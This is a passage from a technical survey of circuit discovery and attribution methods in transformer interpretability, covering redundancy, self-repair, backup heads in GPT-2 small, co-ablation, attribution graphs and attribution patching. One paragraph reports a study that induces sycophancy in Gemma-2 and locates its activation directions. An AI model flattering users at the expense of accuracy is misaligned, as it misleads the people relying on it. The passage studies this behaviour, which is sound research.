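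Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss some or all of the inputs to an OR gate, depending on how they search. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) tests connections one by one and permanently deletes each one that seems unimportant. At an OR gate, it deletes the first input it tests, since doing so has little effect on the output, and then keeps the other, so which input survives depends on the order of the search. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over all connections at once, also keeps one OR input, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates effects from gradients, scores each connection with all the others intact and so finds neither input.

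A circuit can therefore work well and still be missing parts. To reproduce the model's output by itself, it needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. For its removal to destroy the behaviour, it needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. Chen and colleagues call this second property completeness, which is unrelated to whether scores sum to a total.

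For example, Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit for the IOI task with a smaller one that had no backup or negative name-mover heads. Run by itself, the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. The smaller circuit's gaps showed only when they removed the same heads from it and from the full model. The model then did much better than the circuit because it still had the parts the circuit lacked.

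### Testing from both ends

Chen and colleagues propose running every search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They class connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. To combine the searches into one circuit, they add each connection's two effects before deciding whether to keep it. For Edge Pruning, they learn a separate mask for each objective and average the two, because the objectives can interfere when a single mask is trained on both.

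Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, which were IOI, completing a range of years, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun. At equal sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising-only circuit. The gap was widest for EAP, as the analysis predicts. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per method with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. On the IOI task with 1,000 connections, noising-only circuits differed on about 22 more connections than combined circuits did under ACDC, and on about 90 more under Edge Pruning. The difference was about 5 for EAP, which involves little randomness.

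These gains are moderate and were measured by removing the circuit. Chen and colleagues concede that combined circuits are not significantly better at reproducing the model's output, which makes it hard to demonstrate that they are superior. The gate analysis implies this lack of improvement, since a circuit needs only one input per OR gate to reproduce the output.

The labels need more caution. If one search returns a longer list than the other, ADDER connections near the cut-off appear on only one list and get mislabelled as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues therefore make the lists equally long, which they found gave acceptably few errors. As a check, they removed one or two connections from the same gate. Removing one OR connection changed little, but this is partly because connections are classed as OR when removing one has a small effect. The AND result is more informative. Removing two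 AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, so the pair seems to work as a unit.

The gate types also fit the roles of the heads they connect. In the IOI circuit, AND gates tend to join heads with different functions, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head that both feed an induction head. OR gates mostly join heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. However, the proportions of the gate types seem to depend more on the search method than on the network. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER gates, while Edge Pruning returned mostly ADDER connections.

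Testing each component both by removing it from the intact network and by restoring it after all the components have been removed does not solve the general problem either. Chen and colleagues derive their results for a receiver that connects to the output with no further gates in between. Suppose instead that the output is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are both intact or if A₃ and A₄ are both intact. Removing any one of the four changes nothing, because the other pair still works. Restoring any one also changes nothing, because its partner is missing. All eight effects are zero, although the four components account for the entire output. Only intervening on two or more at once can reveal this.

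### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers discussed these cases long before interpretability researchers did. In the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event E depends on an event C if E happens given C and would not have happened without it. An ablation experiment applies the same test to a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has therefore inherited the theory's known problems.

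Overdetermination occurs when an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and it shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the counterfactual test implies that neither rock broke the bottle. An OR gate with both inputs on has the same structure. In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, the third neuron is saturated, so ablating only one of them barely lowers its activation.

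The two neurons may even have different functions. For example, one might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, with both feeding a component that predicts country names. They may be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but would behave differently on a broader one. Mueller therefore recommends varied data and two-sided interventions, in which the experimenter ablates a component where it is active and injects its activation where it is not.

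A related problem is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and another is in reserve. Suppose that Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's rock, which would have broken it if Suzy had missed, arrives too late. Mueller counts backup heads as preemption and writes that simple ablation would discover the first cause but not the second. That seems to overstate what ablation can do. If the backup compensates fully, removing the first cause doesn't change the outcome either, just as preventing Suzy's throw would not save the bottle. An experimenter can find the first cause only if the backup compensates incompletely, or by measuring something other than the final outcome. Once the first cause is known, the experimenter can find the second fairly easily by ablating the first and testing everything else again, whereas simultaneous causes provide no such starting point.

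Mueller argues that these puzzles arise even when causes are not treated as all-or-nothing, because a component with a small effect still falls below the threshold a researcher uses to decide what belongs in a circuit. Mueller also argues against accepting a few missing components to keep the search tractable, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missing components would not be a random sample.

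It is less clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, although preemption was well documented. When several components push in the same direction, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

Later evidence is suggestive. The OR connections in GPT-2 small resemble the two rocks, since the induction heads that feed an S-inhibition head are all active in the intact model. But GPT-2 small is not a large model, and the redundancy holds at particular connections, not for whole heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a large effect when they removed all of induction head 5.5.

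In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in a larger model, Google's Gemma-2. They used personas to induce three styles of agreement (warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding) and found eight directions in the model's activations for each style. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for the flattering style, 86% for the warm style and 40% for the conflict-avoiding style. Removing them from a run that already had the persona caused less than 7% disruption. An input to an OR gate is likewise sufficient but unnecessary, but these results don't prove that the directions act as OR inputs, because the removal applied only at the last token, and later layers could still have read the same information from earlier positions. They also did not test whether other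 components were already doing the same work (overdetermination) or began to do it after the removal (preemption).

### When dependence does not carry over

Mueller's other main argument concerns chains of dependence. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder, and survival depended on ducking. But survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

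Let x be 1 if the boulder rolls and d be 1 if the hiker ducks, with d = x. Survival is then

y = 1 − x(1 − d)

When the boulder is rolling, y is 1 if the hiker ducks and 0 otherwise, so ducking has a remove-one effect of 1. If x changes from 0 to 1 and d changes in response, y stays at 1. The boulder affects survival through two paths that cancel. It lowers y by 1 directly and raises y by 1 by making the hiker duck.

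In a circuit diagram, arrows from A to B and from B to the output therefore do not establish that A affects the output. Mueller cites a condition from Joseph Halpern that would guarantee it: A can bring about every value of B, and every path from A to the output runs through B. Single heads and neurons rarely satisfy this condition, because each later component has many inputs and the residual stream provides paths around every component. All paths do pass through the whole residual stream at the end of a layer, but it is too large a unit to interpret. Mueller therefore advises reading each arrow as a claim about only the two components it connects.

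The opposite mistake is to keep only components that affect the output. An earlier study found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the feature had no incoming arrows, so the circuit didn't show what activated it. Mueller ran the same search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit led from features for specific numbers, through features for number sequences, to features for increasing sequences. None of these was in the original circuit, although they explain how one of its main parts works. The wider search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the choice of texts more than the general mechanism. Keeping every local dependence would also soon make a circuit unreadable.

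### Backup heads, the hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers found preemption in language models by accident. Wang and colleagues noticed that every class of head in their IOI circuit had several members, and they wanted to check that they had not missed any name-movers. They expected the task to fail when they ablated all three name-mover heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path-patching search in the ablated model, other heads now had direct effects on the logits, and they labelled the eight strongest backup name-movers.

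These eight heads already did different things in the intact model. Four behaved much like name-movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. The last two copied the wrong name, as one favoured the first occurrence of the repeated name and the other seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them.

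They also doubted that the circuit was complete. Removing the same random set or whole class of heads from both the circuit and the full model still gave similar results. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the results differ as much as possible, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

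McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave self-repair its popular name in *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family during factual recall. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer with the change in that logit when they ablated the layer. The two would match if the outputs of later layers stayed the same. The change was often smaller, because a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for self-repair.

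Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended this work in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text like the models' training data rather than one narrow task. Self-repair appeared throughout, but it was partial and noisy. Depending on the prompt, later components restored anywhere from little of the lost effect to more than the head had contributed.

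Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair, neither of which requires a dedicated backup. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, this step magnifies what remains, which alone could repair up to 30% of the head's direct effect. The other, which they called anti-erasure, involves some MLP neurons that partly cancel what a head has written. When the head writes nothing, these neurons cancel less, so the loss is smaller than the head's contribution would suggest.

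### Large direct effects and small total effects

All these mechanisms drive a wedge between two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logits. The total effect of removing it also includes the reactions of everything downstream:

total effect = direct effect − compensation

In the IOI circuit, all of the compensation can be traced to its sources. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each group of heads in GPT-2 small added directly to the logit difference before and after zeroing the three name-movers. The row for the rest of the model comes from subtraction, and the figures are rounded.

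| Source | Name-movers intact | Name-movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name-movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Rest of the model | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name-movers supply almost all of the logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28, because changes elsewhere restore about 89% of their contribution. The eight backup heads account for only half of this recovery. The other half comes from other heads, whose combined contribution goes from negative to positive. Normalisation cannot fully explain this change, since rescaling a negative sum leaves it negative. The two negative name-movers are a likely source, because they have less to suppress once the name-movers are removed.

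Self-repair has the same structure as the hiker example, with the ablation in place of the boulder. The ablation lowers the logit difference along one path and triggers a response that raises it along another. A researcher who looks only at total effects would conclude that the name-movers hardly matter. Direct effects show that they do matter, but only because these heads write directly to the logits. An S-inhibition head works almost entirely through other heads, so its direct effect is small even though its total effect is large.

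### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues ask how to find the parts that take over. Measurements on the intact model may contain no trace of them. Suppose that the output is

y = q + (1 − q)·a

where q is 1 while the primary component works and 0 once an experimenter removes it, and a is the backup's activation. With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever a is. Ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero, exactly as for a component that has nothing to do with the task. The two can only be told apart with q = 0, when the output equals a.

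Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), makes this comparison for every candidate. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name-movers, and then

1. ablates each other head u by itself and records how the logits change;
2. ablates the whole of S, and records the logits as a new reference;
3. ablates S together with each u, and records the change from that reference;
4. scores u by the size of the change in step 3 minus the size of the change in step 1.

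The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts. The method doesn't need a right answer or a chosen pair of tokens. Scoring the 141 candidate heads takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run.

Subtracting step 1 removes heads that were important all along. The remaining change in u's effect when S is removed, before taking its size, exactly equals the sum of all cross-interactions, as described in the last section, between u and every non-empty subset of S. If S contains three name-movers, the sum has seven terms, covering three pairs, three triples and one set of four, each including u. CoAx obtains the sum without measuring the individual terms, but it cannot show how much each one contributes, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

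#### What it recovers

Gong and colleagues first tested whether CoAx ranks Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads above the other candidates. They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other candidate. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking by | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
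| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these triples instead of the name-movers gave an average score of only 0.40. Fixing the normalisation at its values from the intact network raised the CoAx score to 0.983, so rescaling does not produce the result.

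The top of the list is weaker than the overall score suggests, with only four of the eight documented backups among the first eight heads and six among the first twenty. Dividing the two sizes in step 4 instead of subtracting them does better, placing all eight in the first twenty, but loses the link to cross-interactions. Measurements on the intact model can also do well if they use relations between heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name-movers scores 0.93 without any ablation. The impossibility argument applies only to intact-model measurements of one component at a time.

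This test may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used attention patterns and copying behaviour in the intact model to draw up a second list of five heads, three of them documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

One experiment tested whether the selected heads carry the repair by ablating the name-movers while holding the top eight CoAx heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads could not react. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding the documented backups fixed instead lowered it by a further 0.57, and holding random sets of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 on average. The largest drop, 1.97, came from holding eight heads chosen because their activity tracks the name-movers, only three of which are documented backups. A large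 drop therefore shows that a group's reaction affects the logit difference, but not that the group is the backup branch.

When the name-movers were removed, the response of a circuit without backups differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the CoAx heads cut this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Choosing heads by their effect after the removal cut it further, to 0.18, although this method is much worse at finding the known backups. Gong and colleagues also compared removing the name-movers and the CoAx heads with removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, only slightly closer than the 1.24 for random heads.

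Evidence beyond the IOI name-movers is weaker. Across four types of head and three prompt forms, CoAx scores correlated positively with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, removing four induction heads plus ten heads selected by CoAx hurt performance more than removing ten random heads. Averaged over model families, though, removing the sets selected by a gradient method that doesn't use the damaged model was slightly more harmful. CoAx also needs the researcher to supply the right primary set, so it cannot discover both halves of a redundant pair on its own.

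#### The test of additivity

Gong and colleagues compared the effect of removing groups of heads with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. All figures are falls in the logit difference, which is 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The effect is 0.28 when only the name-movers are removed and 0.30 when only the backups are. The interaction between the two groups accounts for the remaining 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. Gong and colleagues report that the effects are approximately additive for a random set of heads of the same size, but they give no figure.

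Within each group, the separate effects add up to nearly the joint effect. This shows only that the group's members interact little overall, and it doesn't rule out interactions with components outside the group. The effects of the three name-movers are close to additive, for example, but each is small because the backups compensate every time. A researcher who tested only the name-movers could miss this and trust their separate effects.

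### Whether a dormant backup contributed

On a prompt where the name-movers work as usual, a perfectly dormant backup adds nothing to the logits, and the output would be the same without it. One view is that the backup therefore contributed nothing. Similarly, if Suzy's rock reached the bottle first, Billy's rock did not break it, even if his certainly would have otherwise. Giving the backup credit would confuse what produced the output with what would have produced it in other circumstances.

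The argument for crediting the backup too is that, when the backup is perfect, removing the name-movers also changes nothing. If a remove-one effect of zero proves that a component contributed nothing, then neither the name-movers nor the backup contributed, and the output has no source. To avoid this conclusion, we have to count the effect a component has when other parts are missing. The backup has a large effect when the name-movers are missing, so applying this rule consistently credits both. The Shapley value does this by averaging each component's effect over all combinations of the other components.

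Defenders of the first answer can reply that the two differ in another way, because the name-movers wrote the model's answer into the residual stream and the backup did not. Comparing final outputs can't capture this difference, which lies in the process that took place. The distinction works well for heads that write to the logits, but it is harder to apply further upstream, where a component's output matters only through what later components do with it, and several of them may use it in opposite ways.

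The backups in GPT-2 small don't fit either answer neatly, because they already contribute while the name-movers are intact, together adding 0.57 to the logit difference. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name-movers in steps of a quarter, the average effect of removing a backup rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.10, with no threshold at which the backups switched on. So the backups normally contribute to the output and can contribute more when the name-movers weaken. Some theories of causation assign degrees of responsibility in cases like this.

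How much the capacity should count depends on what the attribution is for. An account of how the model produced "Mary" on one occasion can leave it out, but anyone trying to find which heads to remove so that the model can no longer do the task has to include it, because removing only the three name-movers leaves 2.29 of the original 2.57.

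## Additive scores from a linear stand-in for the network

One way to get scores that sum is to explain a simpler function in place of the network. In a linear function

f(a₁, …, aₙ) = b + w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ

the effects of the parts add up exactly, with no interaction to allocate. Transformers are not linear, but a researcher can make one behave linearly on a given prompt by holding some of its calculations constant, or can fit a linear function to its behaviour. The scores then sum because of how the researcher built the stand-in. How much they reveal about the network depends on what the stand-in leaves out.

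### Direct logit attribution

The last step of a transformer needs little simplification, since the final residual stream is already a sum of component outputs. The only obstacle is the normalisation just before the logits. In GPT-2, this step subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies fixed weights and a fixed bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so it can be merged into the matrix that computes the logits. Let d be the resulting direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. Then

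logit difference = (d·c₁ + d·c₂ + … + d·cₖ) / σ + constant

where c₁ to cₖ are the token embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. Direct logit attribution gives component i the score d·cᵢ/σ, using the value of σ from that run. The last section's table of what each group of heads added to the logit difference consists of scores of this type.

The sum is exact, but it treats σ as a constant even though every component affects σ. For simplicity, suppose that normalisation divides a vector by its length and that the logit is the first entry of the result. If component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4), the stream is (3, 4), with length 5, so the logit is 0.6. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0. But without B, the length would be 3 and the logit 1, so B lowers the logit by 0.4.

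Direct logit attribution also treats every component's output as fixed, so it misses self-repair and gives almost no credit to heads that affect the logits through other heads. The scores correctly describe what each component wrote to the logits in one run, but they poorly predict what happens when a component is removed.

### Path expansion

Crediting earlier components means tracing each output back to the tokens it came from. Elhage and colleagues' algebra does this for a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP blocks. Let tⱼ be a vector that identifies the token at position j, W_E the matrix that turns it into an embedding, and W_U the matrix that turns the stream into logits. Head h copies information from position j to position i with attention weight Aʰᵢⱼ, and a fixed matrix Wʰ determines what it copies and how it writes the result. Leaving normalisation aside, the stream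 at position i is

xᵢ = W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wʰ W_E tⱼ

and multiplying by W_U gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ W_E tⱼ

Each term is one path from a token to the output. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms carries one token through one head. With 12 heads and a prompt of ten tokens, the logits at the last position are a sum of 121 terms.

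The terms are linear in the tokens only if the attention weights are constants, but a head computes those weights from the same tokens, through its queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the weights separately with a thought experiment in which someone runs the model twice, saving the attention patterns from the first run and imposing them on the second, which makes the second run a linear function of the tokens.

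A two-layer model has a further set of terms, one for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. Each pair acts as a "virtual" head that moves information in two steps. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 kinds of path. Elhage and colleagues measured how much each length of path matters without writing out the terms. They

1. ran the model and saved its attention patterns;
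2. ran it again with these patterns imposed and zeros in place of every head's output, saving what each head would have written, so that only the direct path reached the logits;
3. ran it with the outputs saved in step 2, which added all paths through one head;
4. ran it with the outputs saved in step 3, which added all paths through two heads.

The change in loss from one run to the next gives the contribution of each path length. In the two-layer model, the two-head paths contributed little, and most of the reduction in loss came from single heads in the second layer.

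Elhage and colleagues stress that the small contribution of two-head paths does not measure influence through queries and keys. The most important second-layer heads were induction heads, which depend on a previous-token head to influence their attention patterns. The experiment held those patterns constant, so no path in the sum includes this influence.

Normalisation also makes the sizes of paths hard to compare, because paths through different layers go through different divisions by σ. Elhage and colleagues treat each division as a reweighting of all the paths that pass through it.

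### Attribution graphs

MLP blocks are a bigger obstacle, since they apply a nonlinear function to their inputs and freezing attention does nothing about that. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP blocks with a substitute that is easier to trace. Their cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the MLP outputs from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature in layer k reads the residual stream there, and its activation is

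a = JumpReLU(encoder · stream)

where JumpReLU returns its input if this exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The feature can then contribute to the MLP output of layer k and every later layer. On an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average.

A model that runs on these features alone is a rough copy. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt they want to explain, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. They

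- fix the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values in the original run;
- add to each MLP output the difference between the original and the transcoder's reconstruction, as a constant.

These constants become error nodes in the graph. An error node sends arrows to later nodes but receives none, because nothing in the graph explains its value. The other nodes are active features, token embeddings and output logits.

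With attention and normalisation fixed, the weight of the arrow from source s to target t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the stream and the frozen heads. The arrows into a feature sum exactly to its input before the threshold. If a feature receives 3 from one source, −1 from another and 0.5 from an error node, its input is 2.5.

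This makes the scores additive at each node, but we still need a rule for combining the arrows along a path through several features. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values, rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply these shares along each path. The shares in the example are 67%, 22% and 11%, so the source that suppresses the feature gets 22% of the influence on it. The influences on the output always sum to 100%, but they no longer divide up the logit, and they don't show when two paths cancel.

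For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each initial in the right place, then to features for "say DA_" and "say DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

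Several other kinds of overlap are missing. An inactive feature has an activation of 0 and therefore no arrows, so an inactive backup doesn't appear. A feature that others have suppressed doesn't appear either, even when its inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people and facts suppress features that would make the model decline to answer. As one remedy, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on.

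The paths in the graph also depend on the choice of transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it omits a sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If this sequence also occurs in the original model, the merged graph has the wrong paths even though its sums are exact.

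#### How well the graphs predict interventions

The local replacement model is built to match the original on a given prompt, so a test is informative only if it changes something. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores. Influence scores also predicted an ablation's effect on the output better than direct arrows or activation strength did.

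A stricter test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The changes differed more in size than in direction, and the mismatch in size was worse with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause this mismatch.

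Their targeted experiments usually had the expected effects, but setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the prediction, so they had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. This suggests that each intervention captured only part of the mechanism. They also chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Interventions are nearly certain to confirm direct arrows, because these arrows describe fixed linear connections that the intervention also uses, so effects two or more steps away are better evidence.

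All of these experiments also kept attention patterns fixed in the original model, so they test how well the graph predicts a network whose attention patterns cannot change. They do not measure how much the frozen attention leaves out. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws these graphs for openly available models. Researchers from five organisations, in a collaboration led by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, have replicated and extended the method.

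### What a frozen attention pattern leaves out

An attention head's output is a product of where it looks and what it finds there. Take a single position, and let A be its attention weight and v the information that the head copies from it. If these change from A₀ and v₀ on the corrupted prompt to A₁ and v₁ on the clean one, the change in the head's output is

A₁v₁ − A₀v₀ = A₁(v₁ − v₀) + (A₁ − A₀)v₀

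A method that freezes attention at its clean value counts only the first term. With a baseline of v₀ = 0, the second term is zero, so the scores add up to the full change in output. If A and v both go from 0 to 1, removing either would remove the whole output, as in an AND gate, yet the method assigns 1 to the copied information and 0 to whatever directed the attention. Switching on attention first and the information second gives this same split, and the opposite order would reverse it.

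When the baseline is another prompt, the omitted term can be the whole effect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* compares "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence in which Mary gives the bag. Every activation before the repeated name is identical in the two runs, because earlier positions can't receive information from later ones. A name-mover head therefore has the same information available at the first "John" and the first "Mary" in both runs, but it switches which of the two it attends to. At these positions v₁ − v₀ is zero, so a sum with frozen attention attributes none of the change in the answer to them.

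Ameisen and colleagues report the same failure in their graphs. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features on the correct option, but not how it determined that the option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

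So a sum of parts explains the output in a limited sense. Given the attention pattern, the sum shows what information reached the output and how much each piece added. It does not explain why this information arrived instead of other information, which is often what the researcher wants to know.

Attention can be traced too, but in a different form. A head's attention score, before the softmax function turns scores into weights, multiplies a query by a key. If the query is a sum of contributions q₁ + q₂ + … and the key is a sum k₁ + k₂ + …, then

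score = Σₘ Σₙ qₘ·kₙ

which is an exact sum over pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues propose this as a way forward and note that the number of terms grows with the square of the number of features. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 pairs to consider, and several heads may share the work. These scores also belong to pairs, so crediting single features would require another rule for splitting each product.

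### Attribution patching

Freezing attention sets its response to zero. A gradient instead approximates that response by a straight line. Let a be one component's activation, with everything before it and beside it held fixed, and let f(a) be the output after later components have reacted. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(a) ≈ f(a₀) + (a − a₀)·∇f(a₀)

where ∇f(a₀) is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. Attribution patching uses this to estimate both standard patching effects:

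- keep-one effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted)·∇f, with the gradient from the corrupted run
- remove-one effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted)·∇f, with the gradient from the clean run

The method is attractive because it needs only two forward runs and one backward run to produce estimates for every component, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Ordinary patching would take too many runs to be practical for individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla.

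The estimates sum within a layer, so the score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores. They do not sum across layers. If component A affects the output only by switching on component B, both can get the full effect as their score, and adding them counts it twice. Edge attribution patching avoids this at each receiving component by scoring connections:

score(u → r) = (u_clean − u_corrupted)·(gradient with respect to r's input)

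Because r's input is a sum of earlier outputs, the scores of all connections into r add up to the estimate for r's whole input. A head's query, key and value inputs can each count as a separate receiver, so this method, unlike an attribution graph, can score a connection's effect on where the head attends.

#### A saturated function

What the scores sum to is the change that the straight line predicts, which can be far from the change that occurs. Suppose that two components, each 0 when corrupted and 1 when clean, feed a function that levels off at both ends:

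y = 1 / (1 + e^−(10(a₁ + a₂) − 5))

Then y is 0.007 with neither component on, 0.993 with either one on, and almost 1 with both on. The components are redundant, and their true joint effect is 0.993.

| Measure | Each component | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Remove-one effect | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Estimate from the clean run | 0.000003 | 0.000006 |
| Keep-one effect | 0.987 | 1.973 |
| Estimate from the corrupted run | 0.066 | 0.133 |

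Both estimates come from flat parts of the curve and miss the steep rise between them. The first is still fairly accurate, because the remove-one effect is also close to zero. Its problem is redundancy, which would affect even a perfect estimate of the remove-one effect. The second is a poor approximation, because patching would have found both components and the gradient barely detects them.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda compared estimates from the corrupted run with actual patching. The two agreed well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, and for queries, keys and attention patterns, but the estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. Normalisation makes the size of a change relative to the stream important, and patching the whole stream is a large change, so a linear approximation is unlikely to hold. The first MLP block seems to act as an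 extension of the token embedding, and there may be no smooth transition from one word to another.

Nanda found that the linear approximation's errors can accidentally help reveal backup heads. These heads react to changes in the name-movers in nonlinear ways that largely cancel over the full step from corrupted to clean. A gradient measures only the start of that step, so it may give these heads a large score where patching finds little effect. This works only for backup heads that are already somewhat responsive.

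#### Corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues looked for cases where attribution patching misses components that patching would find, and corrected two of them in a method called AtP\*. They aim to estimate the size of the remove-one effect.

One problem with the linear approximation is that it can miss large effects when attention is saturated. Suppose a head's score for one position exceeds that of its only rival by 10, so the position gets 99.995% of the attention. Patching in a corrupted key lowers the margin by 12, to −2, and the attention falls by 88 percentage points, to 12%. The linear approximation predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points, because the gradient at the clean value is tiny. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this problem for induction heads in 2021. They observed that a confident head would have a small gradient on its keys, which would hide the earlier token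 that made the match possible.

AtP\* recalculates the attention weights after each change to a query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows them. In the example, it would multiply the true fall of 0.88 by the output's sensitivity to the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, it removed most of the errors that Kramár and colleagues found for the parts of attention heads.

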